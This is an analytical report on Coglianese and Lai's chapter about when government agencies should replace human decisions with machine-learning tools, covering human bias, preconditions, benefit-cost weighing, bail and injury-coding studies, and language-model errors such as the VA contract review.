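# "Assessing Automated Administration" by Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai

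## What the chapter asks and where it came from

*Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), by Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, is a handbook chapter about when government agencies should adopt automated administration, the use of AI tools to replace, or largely take over, decisions that staff now make. Some uses are routine, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' software for sorting workplace-injury reports from more than 200,000 businesses into categories. In other uses, software would determine who gets a disability benefit or a pilot's licence. Coglianese and Lai apply the same test to all these uses. The tool must do better at the specific task than the existing human process, with its actual errors, delays and costs, but it need not be perfect.

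Coglianese teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania and heads its research programme on regulation. Lai graduated from Penn's law school in 2021 and was clerking at a federal appeals court when the preprint appeared on 13 April 2022. They wrote the chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen and colleagues. Oxford University Press began releasing the handbook online, article by article, in 2022 and published the printed volume in 2024. The published table of contents lists the piece as chapter 23 of 49, with the title "Assessing AI-Automated Administration". In this report, "the chapter" means the preprint, which is free to read; the published wording may differ.

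Coglianese and Lai use "AI" to mean machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify. Their end note includes both supervised learning, in which the software trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for structure in unlabelled data. In a seminar at Harvard's Kennedy School, Coglianese (2021) explained that in older statistical methods an analyst chooses the variables and the form of the equation that joins them. With machine learning, people set the objective and supply the data, and the software searches for the variables and the form that predict best. The result can be very accurate but hard to explain in causal terms that an applicant, or the official in charge, would recognise as a reason.

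The preprint came out seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well before agencies used chatbots widely. It mentions chatbots only in passing, as a way to spare callers hours on hold or to reset office passwords. The language models behind today's chatbots are a form of machine learning, so the chapter's definition covers them, but most of the advice assumes a system trained for one task on data about that task.

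### Earlier versions of the argument

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the earliest work behind the chapter, Coglianese and Lehr asked whether US administrative and constitutional law would allow agencies to rely on machine learning. David Lehr was then a research affiliate of the Penn Program on Regulation, which Coglianese directs. In a short summary of the article, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), they distinguished software that decides an individual's claim for a benefit or a licence from software that chooses which of many possible rules an agency will write into law. They concluded that both could fit within existing doctrine. They also called legality "only one criterion" and urged "measured optimism" about the rest, which left open how an administrator should decide whether a lawful tool is worth using for a particular task.

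Coglianese took that up in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a December 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). He has likened ACUS, a federal agency, to an internal think tank on good government practice. The report added a long catalogue of the ways human decisions go wrong and a framework for choosing when to automate. Coglianese credits Lai with "major contributions" to its first two parts, on human limitations and the promise of machine learning, so she had contributed to the argument before she co-wrote the chapter.

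In the same month, the Conference adopted Statement 20, on agency use of AI, and the Federal Register published it in January 2021. According to Coglianese, who was a public member of the Conference and chaired its rulemaking committee, the report contributed to the statement. In it, the Conference acknowledges agencies' growing interest in AI and advises them on handling its dangers and realising its benefits. The statement isn't binding on agencies because the Conference can only advise them.

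Coglianese and Lai then reworked the report as a sixty-page article in the Duke Law Journal, *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022). Its central question is which will work better, "human algorithms or digital ones", and they wanted officials to look for "demonstrable improvements over the status quo" case by case. A law-school profile of the article, *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, reports that they also reviewed research on how machine learning had performed against existing results in public-sector tasks, and considered three methods of balancing the values at stake.

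The handbook chapter is much shorter, at about fourteen pages before the references, and combines the two lines of work. Its middle part condenses the 2017 legal argument. The part before it, on human failings, and the part after it, on choosing whether to automate, come from the report. The chapter also keeps the report's three-part scheme for that choice, in which winning acceptance from courts and the public is a separate step. According to the law-school profile, the Duke article had two kinds of criteria, followed by planning, public participation and procurement as strategies.

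### Why it begins with human error

In the 2021 seminar, Coglianese explained why his guidance on buying software starts with human decision-making rather than the software. Most writing on government AI dwells on its dangers, he said, and people are so used to the failings of human officials that they need reminding of them. His ACUS report cites research on "algorithmic aversion" showing that people often trust a machine less than a person even when the machine is more accurate, and may forgive its mistakes less readily. An official who lists only the tool's defects is therefore comparing it with a human process whose own defects go unnoticed.

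Coglianese and Lai explain the phrase "human algorithms" in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, an essay they published in The Regulatory Review in April 2022. They use "algorithm" to mean a series of steps that leads to a result, such as a cooking recipe. The brain follows such steps through networks of neurons, as do legislatures, courts and agencies through their procedures. In this sense, government already runs on algorithms, which, like digital ones, are complex, opaque and prone to bias.

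The phrase is a useful reminder that nobody can look inside a judge's mind any more than inside a neural network, but it is a little imprecise. Nobody wrote down the steps a judge's mind follows, and nobody can rerun a judge on the same file with one fact changed, as a tester can with software. An official can also notice that a case is unlike any the rules were written for, and ask someone about it. The argument doesn't depend on this wording, because it needs only two ways of reaching a decision whose results can be measured.

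The chapter sorts the limitations of individual judgement into six kinds:

- Memory, fatigue and ageing. Working memory holds only about four items at a time, tired people process information badly, and memory declines with age.
- System neglect. People react too strongly to a signal and too little to the system that produced it, as when a forecaster seizes on one bad month in a series that always jumps about.
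- Loss aversion. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. By the ACUS report's account, people tend to accept a gamble only if they could win more than double what they could lose.
- Hindsight and availability bias. Past events look more predictable than they were, and recent or vivid harms look more common than they are.
- Confirmation bias. People favour evidence for what they already believe. Danish politicians who compared two schools chose the better performer when the labels were neutral, and did worse when the labels revealed which school was private and which public.
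- Racial and gender bias, which can shape a judgement without the person's knowing it.

Putting people in a group does not reliably help. Coglianese and Lai cite research finding that groups tend to exaggerate a bias their members share. Groups are also prone to groupthink, in which the wish for consensus suppresses dissent and keeps members from weighing the alternatives, and to social loafing, in which members make less effort because others share the work and the blame. Even a diligent group can produce incoherent results. Suppose one member ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes.

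The chapter's most dramatic examples are the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the US response to the pandemic in 2020. Coglianese and Lai wisely do not claim that AI would have prevented any of them. Each depended on decisions with few close precedents, and machine learning needs large numbers of similar past cases.

Coglianese and Lai's evidence from routine work is more relevant. They write that judges' criminal sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race, citing a 2014 study of federal cases by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr. In the ACUS report, Coglianese had cited the same study for the influence of prosecutors on federal sentences. Anyone who wants to automate sentencing has to know whether the disparity comes from judges or prosecutors. If it enters when prosecutors choose the charges, a tool that replaces only the judge's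 step will base sentences on those charges and pass the disparity on.

The other example is disability benefits, where awards differ markedly from one official to another. Coglianese's report cites a 2011 study by independent researchers, which found that the fifteen most active judges in one Dallas Social Security office awarded benefits to anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of applicants. Three judges granted no more than 30 percent of claims, and three others granted more than 70 percent. The Social Security Administration sharply disputed aspects of the study. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, as Coglianese suggested in his seminar, a spread that wide means that chance decides many claims.

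Differences in award rates show that judges are inconsistent, but not which judges are right. If one judge grants 20 percent of disability claims and another grants 80, software that applied a single rule and granted 50 percent would remove the inconsistency, but it might still turn away many people who qualify. To measure accuracy, someone has to establish independently who was disabled.

### What follows from human error

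Coglianese and Lai conclude from this record that the limitations of human decision-making "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools". Taken literally, this goes too far, because showing that a tool is better requires comparing its error rate with that of officials, and the psychology of officials bears only on theirs. If officials wrongly decide 15 of every 100 claims, a tool would improve on them if it got 10 wrong and do worse if it got 20 wrong, but the evidence about the officials would be the same in either case. Coglianese is more careful in his own report, where he writes that human limitations do "not automatically mean" that digital systems will always perform better, only that "room for improvement exists".

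AI is also not the only way to improve human performance. The same report describes the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a single page of yes-or-no questions that uses no machine learning. The checklist makes up for the limits of memory and, by the report's account, led to significant reductions in deaths and complications. Coglianese and Lai reply that training and overseeing many officials can be costly, ineffective or both, and that one common algorithm may be easier to correct than a large workforce. That is plausible, but an agency would have to check the costs and results for its own task.

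A more awkward difficulty, which Coglianese and Lai concede, is that a tool trained on past human decisions can learn the bias in them. Evidence that officials decided badly is then also evidence that the training data are flawed. How much this matters depends on where the data come from. A tool that predicts which factories break pollution limits can learn from measurements of the pollution they released. But a tool trained to decide disability claims as the Dallas judges did would have only their decisions to learn from, so the worse their record looks, the less one should expect of the tool.

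Direct evidence that particular tools outperform particular human processes would close the gap. The chapter cites some, including studies of bail decisions and pollution inspections, and these support the comparative claim far more than the catalogue of biases does. In the final part, Coglianese and Lai drop the strong language altogether. They write that one can judge whether automation is better only for a specific task in a specific setting, and they call for validation, which means testing whether a system performs as intended and does better than what it replaces. One form they suggest is a pilot in which the algorithm runs alongside the staff for a time before it replaces anyone.

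The sentence about making the case is best read as a reply to critics who would reject a tool simply because it is opaque, biased, or sometimes wrong. Coglianese's report explains well that the choice is between digital and human algorithms, with no "Platonic ideal" available. The argument from human error succeeds against these critics, but it only justifies an agency in considering a tool, not yet in adopting it.

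For an agency that has decided to look, the chapter sets out three steps:

1. Check the preconditions: adequate resources, a precisely defined goal, enough data, and a good fit between those data and the people the system will deal with.
2. Compare the tool with the status quo, in how well it does the task and in what it does to the people directly affected and to society at large.
3. Justify the choice to courts, legislators and the public, with more care the more the tool displaces human judgement and the higher the stakes.

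## Checking that the task can be automated at all

The chapter's first step lets an agency drop an unworkable proposal before paying to compare the tool with its staff. Coglianese and Lai call the four preconditions necessary but not sufficient, because meeting them makes automation plausible but does not show that it would be an improvement. A system with a generous budget, a precise goal and a million suitable records can still make more mistakes than the officials it would replace.

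### The four preconditions

An administrator must establish that the agency has the resources to support a system for as long as it runs. The system needs people to build, test, maintain and oversee it, as well as data storage, computing power and protection against intruders. Contractors can supply much of the expertise, but machine learning needs continuing attention because a system trained on old cases goes out of date unless someone retrains it. The agency therefore needs someone there who can tell when the system has begun to get worse.

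In his 2020 report for the Administrative Conference, Coglianese called the other three preconditions more fundamental than resources. That seems right, because an agency can spend money on engineers and servers, but spending can't settle a goal that Congress left unsettled or produce records of events that never happened.

The goal has to be precise because machine-learning software adjusts itself to score as well as possible on an objective function, which is a goal that people state mathematically. An agency that wants to decide benefit claims accurately can have the software minimise the number of claims whose eligibility it predicts wrongly. If the agency also wants the decisions to be fair, someone must first define fairness in numbers. Coglianese's report gives two possible definitions. One requires awards to match each racial group's share of the applicants or of the population, and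 the other requires wrongful refusals to be equally common in each group.

Equal error rates and equal award rates are different targets. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for a benefit, and 300 in group A and 200 in group B qualify. A tool that made no mistakes would have an error rate of zero for both groups, but it would give the benefit to 60 percent of applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B. To make 250 awards in each group, the agency would have to make 100 mistakes, refusing the benefit to 50 qualified people in group A and giving it to 50 unqualified people in group B.

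Equalizing error rates across groups can also make an imperfect tool less accurate overall. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 10 percent of the qualified people in group A (30 of 300) and 20 percent in group B (40 of 200), with each group's passing score set to minimize mistakes. The agency could halve group B's rate by lowering that group's passing score, which would let in 20 more qualified people. But it would also let in more than 20 unqualified people, because most people just below the old score are unqualified; otherwise, the score that minimized mistakes would have been lower.

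Coglianese expects that such a trade-off will "almost surely" arise, though he also cites research in which reducing bias did not always lower accuracy much. Officials can leave such trade-offs vague and settle them case by case, but an objective function has to express them in numbers. If neither the statute nor public consultation supplies those numbers, the programmers will have to pick them, which is a sign that the goal was not ready to be automated.

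A goal can also be precise and wrong. Coglianese gives the example of child-resistant packaging for medicines and household chemicals. For years, federal regulators tried to reduce poisonings by setting standards for how well a container had to resist children. Containers designed to meet these standards were hard for adults to open, and many adults left the lids off after opening them. Regulators redefined the objective only after discovering this. A machine-learning system would have the same problem because it optimizes only for the stated objective.

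The administrator must establish that the agency has many records of the same kind of case, in a form that software can use. Machine learning finds patterns by comparing cases, and with few cases it can't tell a pattern from a coincidence. Even an agency with enough cases may have the records only on paper, or in separate databases with no common identifier to show which entries belong to the same person or business. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, faced the second problem with two sets of Arkansas records about fatal road crashes. They had to match police narratives to official entries by date, time and road name, and got usable pairs for only three-quarters of the narratives.

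In other cases, records of comparable earlier cases could not exist. Coglianese contrasts reading x-rays to decide whether a miner qualifies for black-lung benefits with judging whether an asylum applicant has a "well-founded fear of future persecution". X-rays are similar enough to compare in bulk, but an asylum applicant may have reasons for fear that no earlier applicant had.

External validity is the degree to which what a system learned from its training data holds for the people and conditions it is applied to. Coglianese and Lai give the example of an economic forecasting system that works well in ordinary years but fails to predict employment in a recession caused by a pandemic. The system might have plenty of data, but none from such a recession. An administrator therefore has to ask who and what the training data cover, how quickly conditions change, and whether new data will arrive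 soon enough to retrain the system.

Coglianese and Lai add that human judgement also fails in unusual conditions, so they require only that the system perform better in them than the people it would replace. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply in advance because, as Coglianese concedes in his report, nobody can be sure that one method will do better than another when conditions are unprecedented. An agency can still watch for a drop in accuracy and keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

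Coglianese and Lai say that automation makes no sense unless each of the four conditions is at least minimally met, though none has to be met perfectly. They do not say where the minimum lies. It presumably depends on how serious a mistake would be. An agency might accept a rough goal and patchy data for sorting its mail, but demand much more before letting software license pilots.

### Three cases from the chapter

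The Bureau of Labor Statistics' coding of workplace injuries easily passes this check. Measure (2017), who worked on the task at the Bureau, describes it in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*. The Bureau collects about 300,000 short descriptions of injuries each year, and each one needs six codes. If a nurse strains her back catching a patient who slips, for example, the codes record her occupation, the strain, the lower back, the event, the patient as the source, and any secondary source. Measure had 1.3 million coded cases for training the neural networks.

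The goal is to assign the code that the Bureau's rules require, which is clear enough but not perfectly so. When regional experts independently coded the same 1,000 cases, pairs of them agreed only 70.4 percent of the time on average. Some descriptions fit two codes, such as a job listed as "firefighter/paramedic". To create a standard for testing, the Bureau had three experts code each case and national staff settle the disagreements. By that standard, Measure's system made fewer errors than the manual process.

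External validity is the weak point. Measure warned in 2017 that a planned change of classification could force the Bureau of Labor Statistics back to manual coding until it had enough cases coded under the new system. The Bureau introduced a new injury classification for cases from 2023 onwards. According to its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), software assigned 95 percent of the codes for the nature of the injury in the 2022 survey and 72 percent in the 2023 survey. The shares for the other injury codes fell by less, while the share for occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification, rose from 83 to 89 percent. The Bureau gives no cause, but the pattern fits Measure's warning. The Bureau was prepared for such trouble. In 2019 slides, it advised moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment.

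It is harder to tell whether sorting public comments on proposed rules can be automated. Coglianese and Lai report that the Federal Communications Commission used an AI tool on 22 million comments about net neutrality, but they cite only a 2014 post on the Commission's blog, so the example is better evidence of demand for such tools than of their quality. Coglianese told Government Executive, in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them and sort the clippings by category, and that language software now does this "so quickly and rather effectively". Past rulemakings supply plenty of comments for such software to learn from.

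The difficulty in automating the review of public comments is choosing the right goal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule, according to the news report *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. That goal is precise, but an agency's legal duty is to respond to significant comments, and one engineer's objection may matter more than 10,000 copies of a form letter. An accurate tally of opinions could therefore still miss a significant comment.

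Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that checking a summary of all the comments may mean reading them all again. He suggests running the software on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis, or testing whether it identifies a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant. With such a test, sorting comments by topic meets the preconditions, but letting software decide which comments deserve an answer would need much stronger evidence.

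The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather fails the check. NASA had money and engineers, and "launch only if the crew will return safely" is a clear enough goal. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before, and had never launched in such cold. No system could have learned from so few flights which combinations of weather and hardware were fatal. Coglianese and Lai use the case to show how fatigue and group pressure lead managers to make bad decisions. They don't claim that AI would have prevented the disaster, and their own checklist supports that caution.

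### Whether general-purpose language models change the list

Like most of the chapter's advice, the preconditions are meant for a system built for one task, which Coglianese's report calls "narrow" AI. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers questions on almost anything. An agency can type in an instruction and get an answer without supplying training data or an objective function, so two of the four preconditions seem no longer to apply.

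Coglianese addressed these models in a 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*. He warns that they can confidently give wrong answers, and reports that on New Year's Day 2026 Gemini named the winners of two college football games that had not yet started, one of them correctly. His main argument is that an agency can check a tool's answers on a specific, repeatable task by scoring them against real-world benchmarks or the decisions of its staff, but cannot do this for a one-off choice.

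His example is the national air-quality standard for ozone. When he asked ChatGPT, it recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency lower the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The agency basically sets one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can count how often such recommendations are correct. Officials would still have to do an impact analysis, as they do now, that compares possible standards, including the present one, and forecasts how each would affect health and the economy.

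Coglianese says that tools like ChatGPT predict likely words without comparing the consequences of different policies, and he limits his conclusion to "the present time". This part of the argument will date faster than the rest. An AI agent that gathered the health studies, ran the calculations for each possible limit and set out its assumptions would be making such a comparison. But it would be helping to carry out the impact analysis, which officials could check step by step. A bare recommendation of 60 parts per billion would be no easier to check if it came from a much better model.

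Coglianese also cites the 2025 review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. By his account, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, "essentially just asked" a language model which contracts were not directly supporting patient care, and the model picked out some that provided critical safety equipment. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and interviewed its author, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. He finished a first version on his second day, using older OpenAI models. The code flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them, and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

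The original reporting supports Coglianese's criticism, with some refinements. The instructions were longer than a single question, but ProPublica found that they left crucial terms undefined, such as "core" medical services and "necessary" consultants. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The safety-equipment contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model flagged it despite failing to extract any of its details. Lavingia's instructions corrected earlier errors only for contracts that the model had wrongly failed to flag.

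It is less clear how much harm the tool did. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but could not establish who made the final decisions. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before it was cancelled, and the department said its staff carried out multiple reviews.

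The episode fits the four preconditions better than it fits Coglianese's category of one-off choices. The department had about 76,000 contracts, so judging them was a repeatable task. Procurement staff could have judged a few hundred themselves and compared the results with the model's before anyone used the list. To do that, they would have had to agree on what "directly supporting patient care" meant, and they would have noticed that the definition was missing.

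Evidence from July 2026 complicates the claim that models are overconfident, since they seem to often decline to answer when allowed to. Bharati and colleagues gave six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the Arkansas crash narratives and asked for six facts about each crash, such as the lighting and whether it happened in a work zone. They gave no worked examples and told the models to answer "unknown" when the text didn't settle the matter. Every model answered "unknown" for more than half of the values. The models' other answers matched the official record 88 to 95 percent of the time.

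Yet a crude set of keyword rules matched the official record on 57 percent of all values, against 38.5 percent for the best model. Much of that gap probably arose because the models were told to rely on the text but were scored against the official record. This is a failure of goal clarity, even though nobody had written an objective function. Officials had coded 98 percent of the crashes as unrelated to a work zone, and the keyword rules returned "no" unless the narrative mentioned one. The models mostly answered "unknown", presumably because police officers seldom write that a crash was not in a work zone. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, the best model and the keyword rules scored about the same.

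Bharati and colleagues could find this out only because Arkansas had already coded the same crashes. An agency that uses a language model needs less of its own data for training, but it needs just as much for testing. Better results elsewhere also relied on labelled cases. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models scored above 0.8 out of 1 at choosing codes for clinical phrases without task-specific training. However, they chose from candidates that a search engine had found among 73,563 labelled concepts, and the researchers needed 437 coded phrases to score them. Since 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has combined the two approaches by further training an open-source language model on its own injury reports. An agency that rents a commercial model has an extra reason to keep test cases, because the supplier can change the model after the agency has approved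 it.

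## Measuring the automated system against the human process

If a task passes this first check, the agency still has to find out whether a tool would do it better than its staff. Coglianese and Lai suggest questions about three sets of effects. For each, the administrator compares the tool with the existing process:

- Task performance. Would automation do the work more accurately, more quickly, at lower cost and with more consistent results?
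- Effects on users, meaning the people and businesses who apply to the system or live with its decisions. How does it treat them? Do some of them suffer disproportionately? Do they feel that it served them well?
- Effects on society. How would automation affect people who never deal with the system? Would the remaining errors have wider consequences, as when a tool licenses an unsafe pilot?

Few automated tools will do better than the human process on every question, so Coglianese and Lai want administrators to estimate the size of each gain and loss and then decide which matter most. The Postal Service might accept some extra missorted letters in return for a large saving. A regulator looking for safety risks on offshore oil rigs should be much less willing to accept more errors to save money.

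Repeat use can be a misleading measure of satisfaction with an automated system. Coglianese and Lai mention that eBay settles disputes with fully automated software, and that customers who have had a dispute are more inclined to use the site again than those who never had one. They take this as a sign of satisfaction, but frequent buyers have more chances to get into a dispute and would probably return more often anyway. The measure is also harder to apply to government benefits, because an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere, while someone claiming a disability benefit has only one place to apply.

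### Three ways to weigh the results

The chapter does not say how to combine these effects into a decision. In his 2020 report for the Administrative Conference, Coglianese considers three methods.

One standard for this comparison is the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The test weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision, and the government's interests, including cost. Courts use it to judge challenged procedures, but Coglianese suggests that administrators could adapt it to choose between staff and software. He finds that the result would then depend almost entirely on accuracy. The claimant stands to lose the same benefit whoever decides, and software will probably cost less than hundreds of officials, so the test "almost seems hard-wired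 to support the digital algorithm" once someone has shown that the tool is more accurate.

In monetised benefit-cost analysis, the analyst puts a dollar value on every consequence and chooses the option with the largest net benefit. Coglianese and Lai object that some consequences may not convert into dollars. If a tool is cheaper and more accurate overall but makes more errors against a racial group that has long faced discrimination, they doubt that one can meaningfully subtract the unfairness from the savings.

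He therefore prefers multi-factor analysis, in which the administrator rates each alternative on a list of criteria without converting the ratings into a common unit. A rough scale of plus, plus/minus and minus is enough. An agency can use the same list to decide whether to invest in a tool, to decide whether to deploy it, and to evaluate it in operation.

An invented example shows how these methods can give different results. An office decides 100,000 claims a year, 80,000 from group A and 20,000 from group B. Its staff wrongly decide 12 percent of each group's claims, at a cost of $300 a claim, and take 90 days. A tool would wrongly decide 7 percent of group A's claims and 17 percent of group B's, at a cost of $60 a claim, and take 2 days.

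| | Staff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all claims | 12,000 (−) | 9,000 (+) |
| Errors in group A | 9,600 (−) | 5,600 (+) |
| Errors in group B | 2,400 (+) | 3,400 (−) |
| Yearly cost | $30 million (−) | $6 million (+) |
| Time per claim | 90 days (−) | 2 days (+) |

On the *Mathews* test as Coglianese adapts it, the tool wins easily, with 3,000 fewer errors and $24 million saved.

Benefit-cost analysis requires a dollar value for each error. At $6,000 per error, the 4,000 errors avoided in group A are worth $24 million, and the savings bring the total benefit to $48 million. The 1,000 extra errors in group B cost $6 million. The tool's benefits therefore exceed its costs unless the office counts an error in group B as more than eight times as bad as one in group A. Without the savings, that threshold would be four. With the savings included but each error valued at $24,000, it would be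 five. Putting a value on the shorter wait would raise the threshold.

The table of pluses and minuses shows group B's loss but does not settle what the office should do about it. Counting the pluses would be a mistake, because the total for all claims is only the sum of the two groups' errors, and an analyst could change the score by splitting or merging rows. Someone has to decide whether the gains justify the loss. Coglianese is right that a dollar total can hide this decision, but the arithmetic is still useful alongside the table. An official who adopts the tool at these prices is treating an error in group B as less than eight times as bad as one in group A, and should be able to defend that judgment.

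### Whether the tool caused the change

An agency that adopts a tool will later want to know whether it worked. Comparing results before and after adoption can mislead, because other things change in the meantime. Coglianese had studied this problem in regulation long before he wrote about AI. The chapter does not cite that work, but a footnote in his 2020 report cites *Measuring Regulatory Performance*, his 2012 paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *The OECD Framework for Regulatory Policy Evaluation* (Meuwese, Scheltema and van der Velden, 2013) lists the 2012 paper among the expert papers behind the OECD's method for evaluating how governments make rules.

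The difficulty is working out how much of a changed outcome the changed policy caused. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) reports Coglianese's warning that "confounders" may explain part of a change that follows a new procedure. A confounder is another factor that affects the outcome, such as a harder or easier set of problems for the regulator.

Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, give an example from air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that failed the federal standard for sulphur dioxide faced stricter rules than counties that met it, and their pollution then fell faster. But when the economist Michael Greenstone allowed for other differences between the counties, he could attribute only a small decrease to the rules, and it was generally not statistically significant.

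Claims about automation can fail in the same way. Suppose an office's error rate falls from 12 to 9 percent in the year after it installs a tool. In the same year, the agency simplifies its claim form, and the error rate at similar offices without the tool falls from 12 to 10 percent. The tool then probably accounts for one point of the three-point improvement. This estimate assumes that without the tool the office would have improved as much as the others did, which is doubtful if the best-run offices volunteered to try it first. Comparing the staff's error rate with the tool's can also mislead. If the tool is used for the easy claims and the staff handle the hard ones, the staff's error rate will rise even if they work as well as before.

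In *Improving Regulatory Performance through Ex Post Evaluation*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese (2012) says that governments that cannot run a randomised experiment can use statistical methods to isolate a policy's effect or, failing that, compare closely matched cases. An agency introducing software is often in a better position than a regulator, because it can choose at random which claims or offices get the tool first. The agency also has to measure outcomes, which the OECD's method separates from outputs. A tool can easily increase the number of claims an office closes in a day, an output, while making it less likely that the right people get the benefit, an outcome.

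### What studies of algorithms and officials have found

The chapter's main evidence is two studies from 2018. Both used records of past decisions to estimate what a tool would have achieved, without putting one into use.

Hino, Benami and Brooks trained software to predict which facilities would fail an inspection for water pollution. The chapter reports that such software could help inspectors identify as many as 600 percent more violators, or seven times as many. An agency would get that result only by sending inspectors wherever the predicted risk was highest. But a factory that knew inspectors would never visit would have less reason to obey the law, and states have separate inspection budgets. When Hino and colleagues kept some chance of inspection for every facility and allowed for the states' budgets, the number of violations found roughly doubled, which is still a large gain but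 much smaller than the chapter's figure suggests.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. According to the chapter, they estimated that using an algorithm could reduce crime substantially without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42 percent without increasing crime.

The estimate is difficult because court records show whether a released defendant committed another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, researchers cannot check its prediction directly. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences in leniency between judges. When courts assign cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore start with the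 people whom lenient judges released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until as many are jailed as under a strict judge, and see how much crime the rest committed. This is a clever way to compare the algorithm with the strict judge, but it doesn't show whether judges would follow the algorithm's advice.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that, and the result was much less favourable. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes it as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect those decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the trial on about 1,900 bail hearings. In a random selection of cases, the judge received scores for the risk that the defendant would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The scores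 were based on the defendant's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turned them into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

Random selection also allows errors to be compared despite the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone who then misbehaves. In an invented example, each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number N would behave well if released. Without the scores, judges release 560 people who behave well and 140 who do not. They wrongly demand bail from N − 560 people and wrongly release 140, for a total of N − 420 errors. With the scores, they release 580 who behave well and 120 who do not, for a total of N − 460. Judges therefore make 40 fewer errors with the scores whatever N is, because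 random selection makes N about the same in both halves.

In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in judges' decisions when they saw the formula's recommendation. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it, and in about 25 percent when they had. They demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, although the formula recommended it in more than a third. Following the formula automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges. No judge did that in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate limits on its performance, but those were enough to show significantly more errors for missed court dates and violent crime. The formula was too harsh, and often recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model in the judge's place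 also did worse than the judges, though a result from 2024 is weak evidence about today's far more capable models.

The trial does not overturn the 2018 estimate, because it covered only one county and its fixed formula, which uses a few facts, is a cruder tool than the algorithm Kleinberg and colleagues built. The error count also gives needless bail and a missed violent crime equal weight, and a court that worried more about violence might prefer a harsher rule. But the trial shows that an agency can't assume a risk score will improve its officials' decisions merely because the score predicts something.

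An agency cannot assume that officials know when to ignore an algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), cited in *Man and machine*, found that about 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 percent did better. An average over all judges can hide this difference, so an agency should test a tool with its own staff and examine each person's results.

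The evidence is stronger for routine sorting tasks such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury coding, where experts could determine the right answer for every test case and no outcomes were missing.

### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing a tool with the status quo leaves out a third option, improving the human process. If the invented claims office introduced a checklist and a second reader, it might cut its staff's errors to 8 percent in both groups, at a cost of $330 a claim. The staff would then make 8,000 errors a year, fewer than the tool, including 1,600 in group B. The tool would still be $27 million cheaper, but it would be the better choice only if the office considered an error in group B less than about three times as bad as one in group A. Against the current process, that threshold was eight times.

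The office could also give group A's claims to the tool and leave group B's with the staff. It would then make 8,000 errors at a cost of $10.8 million. Compared with using the tool for everyone, this would avoid 1,000 errors, worth $6 million, for an extra $4.8 million. Even an analyst who gave group B no special weight would prefer it, unless group B's longer wait outweighed the $1.2 million difference. In this example, choosing which options to compare matters more than choosing how to weigh them. Dividing the claims this way would be hard to defend if A and B were racial groups, but easier if they were people with and without complete employment records.

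A multi-factor analysis can compare more than two options, so the table can include a column for improving the staff's work. If that is as costly or ineffective as Coglianese and Lai warn it can be, the table will show that. In his report, Coglianese compares the decision to automate with the choices agencies have long made between human processes.

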